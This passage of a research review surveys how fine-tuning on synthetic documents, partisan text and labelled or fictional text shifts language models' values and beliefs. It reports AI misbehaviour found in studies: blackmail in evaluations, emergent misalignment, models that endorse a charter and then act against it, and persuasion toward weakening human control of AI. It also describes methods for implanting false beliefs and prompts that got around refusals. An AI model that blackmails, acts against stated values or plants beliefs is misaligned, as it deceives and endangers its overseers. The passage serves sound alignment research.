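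The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the misalignment rate after training was 19%. The unrevised answers also advised the user and presumably gave reasons, so the presence of reasons alone can't explain the result. The content of the reasons and their fit with the values being taught must also have mattered.

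Kutasov and colleagues also used a large set of documents discussing Claude's constitution, combined with fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, and this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, so they are not comparable with the averages above. The stories described a character's reasons as well as its actions, and they helped even though they were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers did not test stories without the reasons, and they are unsure which features of the stories made the difference.

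Of the document types the researchers compared, the most effective either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on a national constitution. The researchers believe that such discussion works better than prescription because it lets a model explore the details. They also asked for a range of tones, including critical and neutral ones, so a set of documents can evidently teach a value even if some of them don't endorse it.

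*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a paper from Google, takes a more cautious approach to criticism. In its early documents, a character would often criticise Gemini and then realise that Gemini had been right all along. The Google team thinks this pattern sent a muddled signal and changed the instructions for writing documents to prevent it, but did not test this change separately from its other improvements. An essay that answers objections also raises criticisms and then responds to them, so argumentative text might have the same problem.

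Even training on documents about the model itself did not make it fully adopt the views they described. Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a value as a fact about a named character without fully adopting it, even when it is supposed to be that character. Such partial learning seems even more likely when the text attributes the view to someone else, such as a transport union.

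### Rules that the demonstrations leave out

Developers can't demonstrate every situation, so they hope that documents will cover the rest. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk is supposed to follow a Charter, which never mentions price and has seven clauses that can decide between crews. For example, a crew must have enough skill for the voyage and have made fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year comes first.

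The documents covered all seven clauses, but the demonstrations included only choices that depended on five of them. The researchers then tested the models on choices that depended on the other two. Control models were trained on unrelated documents, then on the same demonstrations. Both groups learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

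The documents therefore helped one model considerably and the other a little, but neither learned to follow the undemonstrated clauses reliably. In a second setting, the researchers invented a version of the programming language Python with unusual rules, trained models on documents about it, and demonstrated only some of the rules. As fine-tuning went on, the models became worse at following the undemonstrated rules.

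Worked examples in the documents accounted for much of the benefit. About half of the Charter documents worked through a case to a decision, and the rest only described the practice. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full set of documents raised the share of choices that followed the Charter from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised it to 37%. Essays and speeches seldom include worked decisions, so they may change behaviour less than documents designed for that purpose.

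Later training could also cancel the effect of the documents. In another experiment, following the Charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice in every demonstration. In tests where the two motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had trained on Charter documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the clerk passed over the Charter's choice for the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%.

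The odds formula makes this collapse less surprising. Suppose the documents made the Charter motive 1,000 times as likely as the profit motive, and each conflicting demonstration was only twice as likely under the profit motive. Ten such demonstrations would be enough to cancel the documents' effect, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and there were 164 of them. The effect was weaker in the other direction. In a model trained on documents about profit, a 2% share of Charter demonstrations cut profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

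In conversation, the model still recalled and endorsed the Charter about as readily as before, which the formula doesn't predict. Training with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations produced a similar gap between what the model said and what it chose. A Gemma 4 model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew. The Google team also found that its early Gemini models could list the traits in their documents before they reliably showed them in conversation.

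However, these experiments do not test the effect of giving reasons, because most of the documents justify a clause only by saying that the clerk's purpose is to apply the Charter exactly, much like Khursheed and colleagues' assigned rules. Some go a little further, such as one arguing that sticking to the listed criteria lets auditors reproduce every decision. The clauses are also largely arbitrary tie-breakers, so a model can't derive one from the others. By contrast, a model that values affordability can work out which of two paintings to prefer. Better reasons might have carried over to more cases. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

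How long the effect of documents lasts seems to depend on the training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning was itself meant to reduce harmful behaviour. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their 26-question test of moral reasoning, compared with 40% after chat-style training on the same value. Later chat training on unrelated subjects weakened the effect, although it was not meant to oppose compassion.

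### From reasons for values to argument

The cheese experiment suggests that the reasons in an argument could determine which other topics it affects. Suppose one set of essays defends free buses because they help poor families, and another because they reduce pollution. Models trained on the two sets might answer questions about bus fares identically but differ on school meals or wood stoves. Bare assertions that buses should be free would give a model no basis for generalizing to one of these topics rather than the other. Geng and colleagues' results with long political texts also suggest this, though their study concerned prompts rather than fine-tuning.

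In Li and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from documents designed to agree with the demonstrations that followed. Documents without matching demonstrations had much less effect. Ordinary argumentative text, such as a newspaper column arguing for free buses, comes without such demonstrations, so training on it alone may change a model's stated values more than its behavior.

Unlike a debate speech, the documents were also sincere. They were written to teach one specification, and even critical ones belonged to a set that supported it overall. Baines and colleagues went further and avoided denying the profit rule by name in their Charter documents. Many documents described how the model behaves, so they bear directly on the assistant's next reply, unlike a speech about bus fares.

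A corpus of debates would contain arguments for two rival values. In the odds formula, equally strong cases for A and B leave P(A)/P(B) unchanged, and demonstrations that fit both values would again favour neither. Baines and colleagues tried something similar with demonstrations. They mixed 10% that favoured the Charter and 10% that favoured profit into otherwise ambiguous ones, and this removed most of the effect of the earlier documents. None of these experiments used documents that argued for both sides.

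## Fine-tuning on partisan and persuasive text

Magazine columns and parliamentary speeches are closer to everyday argument than the documents a developer writes to teach a specification. Columnists and politicians want to win people over, and those on the same side often disagree about details. Several research groups have fine-tuned models on such text, or on imitations of it, and found that the models' political views usually shifted. It is much less clear whether the models also came to believe the particular claims in the text, because most groups measured general political leanings.

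### Magazines, speeches and answers in character

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo into three models with different politics. RightWingGPT trained on articles from magazines such as *National Review*, extracts from books by writers such as Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to political questions. These totaled 31,848 snippets and 6.8 million tokens. LeftWingGPT trained on a similar mixture of left-leaning text, with 34,434 snippets and 7.6 million tokens. DepolarizingGPT trained on 17.1 million tokens from a think tank and a book that try to reconcile left and right, and from answers written with the same aim.

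Rozado gave the models 11 political orientation tests, such as the Political Compass Test, which place people on a political map according to the statements they agree with. RightWingGPT moved to the right, LeftWingGPT moved to the left, and DepolarizingGPT moved closer to the centre on average. Rozado charts the shifts but does not give their size in numbers. The tests resembled part of the training text, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to political questions. He did not train a model on the articles and books alone, so the experiment can't show how much the real advocacy contributed.

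For *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) collected only real speeches, about 87,000 from European Parliament debates between 2009 and 2023. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 13B Chat on the speeches of each of five party groups, using each speech as the answer to a question asking for an opinion on the debate's topic. They then tested the models on 22 policy statements from a voter questionnaire, each with five options from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The questionnaire covered many of the same policy areas as the speeches, but in a quite different format.

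The original model refused to give an opinion on any of the statements, so the researchers used three prompts that got around the refusals. After fine-tuning, the options chosen by the green and far-right models closely matched their parties' positions. The other models often chose an option and then gave a justification that contradicted it. When the researchers read the justifications and scored those instead, the left-wing and social-democratic models also matched their parties fairly well.

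The model for the centre-right European People's Party fitted poorly on both measures, even though it had the most training text. The collection has 25,455 speeches from this group, compared with 6,398 from the greens. Chalkidis and Brandl suspect that the group's members hold too wide a range of views for the model to learn one position. This explanation agrees with the finding that synthetic documents implant a claim better when they are consistent with each other.

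Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on partisan text it had written itself. They had the model play a Republican and answer 100 broad political questions 20 times each, then trained it on the 2,000 answers. The fine-tuned model then played all three agents in debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". During the debates, each agent repeatedly rated the seriousness of the problem under discussion from 0 to 10.

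In the last round of the debate on racism, the default agent's rating fell from 8.4 with the original model to 5.1 after fine-tuning with a rank-16 adapter and 1.9 with a rank-256 adapter. Larger adapters also damaged the model's general abilities more. Its score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell from 59% to 58% with the smaller adapter and to 49% with the larger one. In the debate on climate change, even the agent playing a Democrat rated the problem as less serious after fine-tuning, although its background story was the same. The training questions covered some of the debate topics, but the model had not trained on debates or numerical ratings.

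The model wrote this text while playing a Republican, and training on it still changed the ratings the model gave as an ordinary American. A human reader might discount answers written to fit a role, but here the role-play evidently did not cancel the effect of training. The researchers had no sincere text for comparison, so the role-play could still have weakened the effect.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. With Republican answers preferred and Democratic answers rejected, the default agent's rating of racism fell to 0.4, while the MMLU score fell only to 57%. Showing the model which side to reject was therefore far more effective than training it to imitate one side. Ordinary training on a debate transcript doesn't show the model which side to reject, because it learns to predict both speakers.

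### An outlook the model already knows

RightWingGPT's 6.8 million training tokens had to cover all of politics. Divided equally among 50 issues, they would provide 136,000 tokens per issue. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 1 and 5 million tokens to implant a single false claim. The comparison is rough, because a political opinion may contradict less of what a model has already learned than a false claim does. Still, it suggests that the training did not implant conservative positions one at a time. Models have already learned a lot about what conservatives think, so a modest amount of conservative text may be enough to make them answer as a conservative would.

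Chalkidis and Brandl's results partly fit this explanation. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 could predict a national party's answers to the questionnaire from little more than the party's name, with an average accuracy of 70%. Accuracy was highest for parties in the green group (81%) and lowest for those in the European People's Party (48%). After fine-tuning, the green group's model was among the best-fitting, and the European People's Party's model fitted worst. Training on the speeches may therefore have worked mainly by indicating whose views the model should express. The far-right group is an exception, because its fine-tuned model fitted well although Llama 2 had predicted its parties' answers less accurately than those of the left-wing group.

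Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much less text and tested models on subjects the text never mentioned. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the models about ten other areas, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another model score the political lean of the replies.

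The right-leaning answers moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. Answers to everyday questions about holidays and food also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Some of the spread can't be a matter of belief, because models trained on right-leaning economics also favoured turning right when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road.

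An argument for lower taxes doesn't involve prison sentences, so the model must have learned to connect the two in pretraining, from text in which people who hold one view often hold the other. Graham and colleagues tested this by putting five of the training answers into the original model's prompt. On new economics questions, the examples moved the model's answers nearly as far as fine-tuning had. On other subjects, they usually moved answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but not as far. The original model therefore already linked economic views to views on other subjects to some extent, and fine-tuning strengthened the link.

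*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for links between political topics inside the network. It fine-tunes four models on each of six topics and distinguishes neurons involved in politics generally from those specific to one topic. If the general neurons exist, training on one topic could affect a model's stance on the others through them.

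Tone mattered even when the content stayed the same. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their economics answers in the friendly style of a chatbot, models trained on the rewritten answers shifted less. Perhaps this is because chatbot prose doesn't suggest a particular kind of author with particular opinions, as academic prose does. The effect of political text may therefore depend on its apparent author as well as its arguments.

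The effect also weakened when the researchers added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data to the training mix. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model still showed a clear shift in only two of the ten areas. A few partisan articles in a large mixed corpus may therefore change a model's outlook far less than the main results suggest. The researchers also found smaller shifts in the open model Gemma 3 12B, of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

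### Stated opinions and stated facts

The experiments so far mostly used training text that expressed or defended opinions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares this kind of training with synthetic document fine-tuning. Half of the study used the political conversations described earlier, whose effects weakened with distance from the training topic but still reached a downstream task. The other half used synthetic documents that presented information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on these documents changed the models' sentiment on questions directly about these topics, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

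The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. If that is right, a column that says "I want free buses" might affect a model's behaviour more than a report that says free buses cut traffic. However, the two halves of the study also differed in subject and format. *From Style to Facts*, which fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on many artificial datasets, found that models generalise knowledge much better from questions and answers than from articles. The conversations might therefore have had an advantage even if they had contained only facts.

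The result also seems to conflict with the work of Slocum and colleagues, whose synthetic documents strongly affected downstream tasks. This may be because the tasks differ. An implanted belief about oven temperature determines what a model should write in a recipe. But a model could fully accept a fact about factory farming and still behave as before, because the fact does not determine what anyone should do about it.

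Text presented as neutral reference material can also change a model's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects. Earlier research had found that Grokipedia leans to the right of Wikipedia. Each model was trained on about 165 to 172 million tokens, roughly 25 times as much text as RightWingGPT was.

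The test used conversations rather than encyclopedia-style text. In each conversation, a simulated user defended one side of a political statement for five turns, and other models judged whether the fine-tuned model accepted the user's argument. Users with left-leaning and right-leaning values each defended both progressive and conservative positions. For example, two users might oppose the same tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it gives the state too much power. The researchers could therefore measure whether a model favoured left-leaning or right-leaning reasoning, separately from which position it favoured.

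| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted the arguments of left-leaning users than those of right-leaning ones. After training on Grokipedia, the preference for left-leaning users nearly disappeared. Training on Wikipedia also reduced it, by 5.7 points in the larger model, about 40% of the reduction with Grokipedia. Some of the change therefore came from further training on encyclopedia articles in general, and the rest from the difference between the two encyclopedias.

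These results show that a slanted reference work can influence a model without openly arguing for anything. Elbouanani and colleagues did not train a model on partisan essays, so the results do not show whether essays would work better or worse. The test also provides little evidence about particular beliefs, because a model could become more willing to accept a right-leaning user's reasoning about a tax without changing its own view of that tax or learning any specific claim from the articles.

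### The habit of taking sides

Training on arguments may teach a model to argue, whatever the arguments are about. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics. They removed 280 arguments that used deception. In each training example, the user stated a claim and the assistant argued for it.

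They then tested the model on 600 claims, most of them unlike anything in the training text. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and a judge model decided whether the reply tried to persuade the user to believe it. The instructions did not ask the model to persuade anyone.

| Type of claim | Original model | After training on arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
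| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The training text did not defend conspiracy theories, so the model can't have learned to believe them from it. The model had apparently learned to pick a position and argue for it. When a user doubted that fresh juice tastes better than bottled juice, the original model praised both, while the fine-tuned one insisted that fresh juice was better. The test probably missed part of this habit because it counted only attempts to persuade someone of a claim, not arguments against one. That might be why the figure for controversial issues did not rise. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, so the experiment needs repeating.

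Such a habit can look like a new belief on a political questionnaire, just as the end of Claude Opus 4's refusals made it appear to move against the arguments in its prompt. The chance that a model agrees with a statement is

P(agree) = P(takes a side) × P(agree | takes a side)

Suppose a model takes a side on a statement 20% of the time and agrees with it in 70% of those cases, so that it agrees 14% of the time overall. If training on unrelated arguments makes it take a side 90% of the time, it will agree 63% of the time, even though its preference between the two sides hasn't changed. A researcher who saw the same increase after training the model on arguments for the statement might mistake it for persuasion. This could be a serious problem, since many chat models often decline to give political opinions. GPT-4 failed to give a valid answer to Rozado's test questions 33% of the time, mostly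 because it responded that it had no political preferences.

Forcing the model to choose removes the neutral option, but it also produces answers that the model might never give in conversation. Researchers therefore still need to count refusals and neutral answers separately.

Persuasive writing can pass on other habits too. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues wrote accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the style of a wellness magazine that contrasts "pure" food with "compromised" food. The content stayed the same. A model trained on the rewritten answers scored 0.49 higher on a measure of credulity about health than the original model, which scored 0.10. Training on the plain version lowered the score slightly. The wellness-style model's score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions also fell, from 0.74 to 0.58.

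Marketing copy for food supplements had a similar effect on that last measure, lowering it to 0.59, even though research supported every claim in the copy. The credulity measure also counted wellness-like language and rose by 0.27 on control questions, so some of the increase was probably stylistic. Style does not explain the weaker pushback as easily. Persuasive text may therefore make a model more accepting of claims the text never makes.

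### Drift with no matching content

Fine-tuning on text that contains no argument and no politics can still change a model's political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one on 98 examples with teams from coastal American states and the other on 99 examples with teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

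He then asked both models nine political questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage, to be answered on a scale from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and their answers shifted in similar ways. They became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model almost always answered 9.

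Terry suggests two explanations. The training may have taught the models to express opinions, because each example answered a question about preferences without hesitation. Or it may have made them less coherent, so that their answers became partly random. When he asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some defended them, but one Southern reply was "My response should have been a 9", and other replies made no sense.

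Random answers can produce a shift that looks political. Suppose a model's average rating is m, and training makes a fraction ε of its answers random on the scale from 0 to 9. Its new average is

(1 − ε)m + 4.5ε

For m = 9 and ε = 0.2, the average falls to 8.1. A model that fully supports gay marriage can only move in one direction, so any damage will make it appear more conservative. Rozado found that 24 chat models leaned left on most of his tests. With such models, noise alone could make training on conservative text look more effective than it is, and training on liberal text less effective.

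Synthetic documents can cause a similar drift, as the smaller Llama model's changed estimates for unrelated statements showed in *What happens when you train models on false facts*. An experimenter can estimate how much of a political shift is unspecific by training one copy of a model on text from the left and another on comparable text from the right. If L and R are the changes in the two copies, then

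shared part = (L + R) / 2, and directional part = |L − R| / 2

The shared part includes drift, a new habit of taking sides, and anything else that both texts cause. The directional part reflects the difference between the texts. The table applies this calculation to Graham and colleagues' economics experiment. The first three rows show political lean, where negative numbers mean right-leaning, and the last two show how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

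| Measure | Change after right-leaning text | Change after left-leaning text | Shared part | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean on other subjects, GPT-4.1 | −0.19 | +0.17 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Lean on other subjects, Gemma 3 12B | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.025 | 0.065 |
| Lean on an outside opinion survey | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Extremity on prompts about hard-right views | +0.19 | +0.08 | +0.135 | 0.055 |
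| Extremity on prompts about hard-left views | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.23 | 0.03 |

The shifts in lean were almost entirely directional in GPT-4.1, so they can't be the kind of drift that Terry found. Training on right-leaning economics, however, made the model's answers more extreme by about the same amount on hard-left and hard-right prompts. Many of these prompts invited extreme answers, and training on either set of opinions seems to have made the model more likely to give them. An alarming answer from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it has adopted the politics of its training text.

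The calculation assumes that the two texts have equal and opposite political effects, which may not be true. Graham and colleagues found that even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. They think this happened because the content was still to the right of the model's original views. Some of the apparent shared drift could therefore be a response to arguments that both texts contain.

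### What a political questionnaire can show

Suppose a model is trained on columns claiming that Velmar's car parks stood half empty when the town made its buses free. On a questionnaire, it then agrees more often than before that the government should spend more on public transport. It may have learned the claim about the car parks and inferred that public transport deserves more money. It may also have adopted the general outlook of people who write such columns, or become more likely to agree with any statement. Comparing its answers with those of a control model trained on the opposite case can largely rule out the last explanation, but can't distinguish between the first two.

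A model's multiple-choice answer may not match what it would write in its own words. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to choose answer letters in public opinion surveys. Training on one topic brought the models' answers closer to those of human respondents on nearly every other topic, but the researchers saw no difference between the fine-tuned and original models' free-form answers. Models can apparently learn how people fill in surveys without changing how they discuss the issues. The contradictions between options and justifications in the European Parliament experiment point to the same problem.

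Written answers can also hide a model's political leanings. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activations in partisan directions, both before and after its training as a chat assistant. On political prompts, the earlier version wrote partisan text, while the chat version stayed balanced under the same push. A neutral reply therefore does not show that the model's internal state is neutral. The internal partisan score moved by the same amount in both versions, but only because the researchers calculated it directly from the push, so it can't show that the push represented the same thing in both.

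An overall score near the centre is also ambiguous. Rozado points out that moderate answers to every question give the same result as strong left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. He thinks DepolarizingGPT's score reflects moderate answers. The difference would matter a great deal for a model trained on both sides of many debates, because it might have accepted one side's case on some issues and the other side's on others. This would show in its answers to individual questions but not in its overall score.

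The studies of partisan text described here did not test whether models had learned particular premises from their training text. Testing whether a model believes such premises requires more specific questions, like those proposed for the Velmar experiment, and challenges like those in Slocum and colleagues' tests of depth.

A further test would separate a claim from the outlook that usually accompanies it. Elbouanani and colleagues did this in conversation by having left-leaning and right-leaning users defend the same position. An experimenter could do the same with training text, for example by fine-tuning a model on columns that support free buses for right-leaning reasons, such as reducing regulation and helping small shops. If the model came to favour free buses while moving to the right on other subjects, the columns would have implanted their conclusion separately from the usual outlook.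 If it moved to the right on everything, including bus fares, the columns' style and values would have had more effect than their conclusion.

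## Disclaimers, fiction labels and assigned roles in the training text

Most partisan text carries no warning to doubt it, but a developer could add a label before training. The label might say that the document is false or fictional, or that its writer was told which side to take. Chat models readily take such labels into account when they appear in a prompt. Most labels have little effect in fine-tuning, although one kind of instruction has completely prevented models from adopting false claims.

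### Warnings that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document before training on it. The plainest version described the text as a "synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. Another labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The longest summarised the false account and identified which parts were untrue.

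The warnings lowered belief in egregious claims and had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Fine-tuning could implant a subtle falsehood, such as the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane, even though every document about it opened with a warning that the document was false.

A model's ability to spot a dubious text evidently gives it little protection during training, and the training can weaken that ability. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the synthetic documents on many subjects as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. After training, models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims,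 as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

Teaching a model about SDF before implanting a claim made no difference either, nor did pasting Wang and colleagues' account of SDF into the system prompt of a model already trained with it. Warnings worked no better in chats than in documents. A warning in the user's message lowered belief slightly more than one in the assistant's reply, but both had an effect only on egregious claims.

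The reason may be the same as for the documents about Sydney with a fiction label. The ordinary web pages in the mix presumably didn't mention the claim, so no training example penalised making it more probable everywhere rather than only after a warning. Egregious claims may be different because making them more probable everywhere means overriding far more of what the model has already learned, so raising their probability only after a warning might be easier to learn. Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

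### Fiction labels and edited gradients

Fiction labels have worked no better. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about invented people and events, including one set in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had statements before and after it that none of it had happened. The trained models treated the claims as false in only about 9% of their answers.

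Penman followed up work by Mayne and colleagues (2026), who named this effect negation neglect. Penman reports that they found it for behaviour as well as facts, and that a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden misbehaved nearly as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels. They also found that a model can in principle fit the documents while respecting the label, but that further fine-tuning eventually moves it away from this solution.

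Penman then removed the labels and altered the gradients instead, using a set of small networks called Goggles. While a model trains on a document, this module reads three things for each token: the activations entering the LoRA adapter, the adapter's current output and the gradient arriving there. It then adds a correction to the gradient before the weights change. Penman trained the module as follows:

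1. Tell a copy of the model, in its prompt, that some content is fictional, and record how it answers questions about that content.
2. Train another copy on documents with the same content and no label, while the module corrects the gradients.
3. Adjust the module so that the second copy's answers come closer to those of the first.

The module minimises

L = KL_claim + λ · KL_locality

where KL measures how far the second copy's next-token probabilities are from a target. For questions about the documents, the target is the answers of the copy that knew they were fictional. For unrelated questions, it is the original model's own answers, so that the module doesn't teach the model to call everything fiction. Penman set λ to 1.

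After this training, Penman froze the module and used it on new documents. Penman also trained a second version to mark content as a test planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table shows the share of answers that treated the claim as false.

| Subject | Plain documents | Documents with fiction labels | Plain documents, fiction module | Plain documents, Redwood module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
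| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% | 99% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% | 98% |

Penman's main figure for the module is about 91%. Across the four rows of the table, the fiction version averages 88% and the Redwood version 95%. Adding fiction labels to the documents did not help overall. The average was 9% with labels and 15% without them, although the dentist's figure without labels is uncertain by 20 points either way.

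The Ed Sheeran result is hard to reconcile with Slocum and colleagues' finding that warnings weaken belief in egregious claims, since the claim that a pop star won the Olympic 100 metres is surely egregious. Penman used a much smaller model and scored its answers differently, which may or may not explain the disagreement.

A simpler method, in-context distillation, worked about as well as the module. It trains the model on the documents while also bringing its answers closer to those of a copy that has the label in its prompt. This gave 95% for Ed Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. But in-context distillation needs a new set of questions and answers for each subject, whereas Penman's module took about 12 hours to train on 16 H100 chips and then worked on subjects it had not been trained on.

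Both methods use answers in which a model calls the content fictional, and a label at the top of a document provides no such answers. Their success shows that a model can store content in its weights together with the fact that the content is fictional, but next-token training on labelled documents seldom produces that result. Penman tested the module only with LoRA on one model of 8 billion parameters, and found that the module failed when the learning rate was lower than the one used to train it.

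### An instruction to pretend

Telling the model to pretend worked far better than any warning. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that repeated a false claim, and opened each chat with a system prompt that set out the false account, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for the tests, the model did not believe the claim, whichever class it came from. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of documents kept the model from believing egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on the test that shows the true and false accounts side by side, but it did not prevent implantation in every case.

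The chat format can't be the whole reason, because chats with an ordinary warning still implanted the plausible claims. Two other explanations seem possible:

- The role explanation, which Slocum and colleagues favour, is that the weight changes mostly affect whatever the model uses for role-play. Without the instruction, the model isn't playing the role, so what it learned stays inactive.
- The prediction explanation is that the instruction already makes the false text likely. The model has little left to learn from the chats, so its weights hardly change.

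The prediction explanation relies on the factor 1 − p in next-token training, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The gradient on that token's score is −(1 − p), so the higher p is, the less the model learns from the token.

For example, a model might give the "450" in "Bake the cake at 450°F" a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.90 when the system prompt contains an instruction to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F.

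| | No instruction | Instruction to pretend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "450" | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Loss, in nats (natural-log units) | 3.91 | 0.11 |
| Size of the gradient on its score | 0.98 | 0.10 |

At the start of training, the instruction reduces the push towards "450" to about a tenth. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect as explaining away, and measures it by how much an instruction raises the log probability of a response:

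A = log p(response | instruction) − log p(response | neutral prompt)

For the single token "450", A is ln 0.90 − ln 0.02, or 3.81 nats. The instruction accounts for nearly all of the original 3.91-nat loss, so the remaining update should do little to make the model output "450" in general.

A tenfold reduction in the gradient might not stop a belief from forming. As a very rough estimate, 40,000 training examples with a tenth of the usual gradient would have the effect of 4,000 ordinary ones. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If the instruction raised the probability to 0.99, the 40,000 examples would have the effect of only about 400. This estimate ignores that the gradient also shrinks during ordinary training as the model learns the claim. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients, so a smaller gradient doesn't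 always mean a proportionally smaller change in the weights.

The prediction explanation does not easily account for the longest warning. That warning also summarised the false account, so it should have made the documents easier to predict, yet it did not weaken the model's belief in plausible claims. Perhaps the model assigns more probability to a correction after a warning that something is false, whereas it assigns more to the claim itself after an instruction to pretend. Researchers could check this by measuring the model's loss on the same text after each kind of opening, before fine-tuning.

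Masking might also explain why the instruction to pretend was less effective on documents than as a system prompt in chats. If the loss includes the opening of a document, the model learns to write the false summary as well as to read it.

### Evidence from inoculation prompting

Experiments on unwanted behaviour help distinguish between the two explanations. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted behaviour, then omits that instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

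In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals, which the instruction didn't mention.

Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, such as the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training text prevented most of this misbehaviour, as did an instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors. A placebo that was worded much like the second instruction but did not mention errors had no such effect. This favours the prediction explanation, because nothing in the placebo would lead the model to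 predict bad code.

Another experiment changed what an instruction predicted without changing its wording. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that it speaks Spanish when the system prompt is "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals under that prompt. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it had not worked before the model learned to associate Bob with Spanish. The same procedure with "You are Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the result is not entirely consistent.

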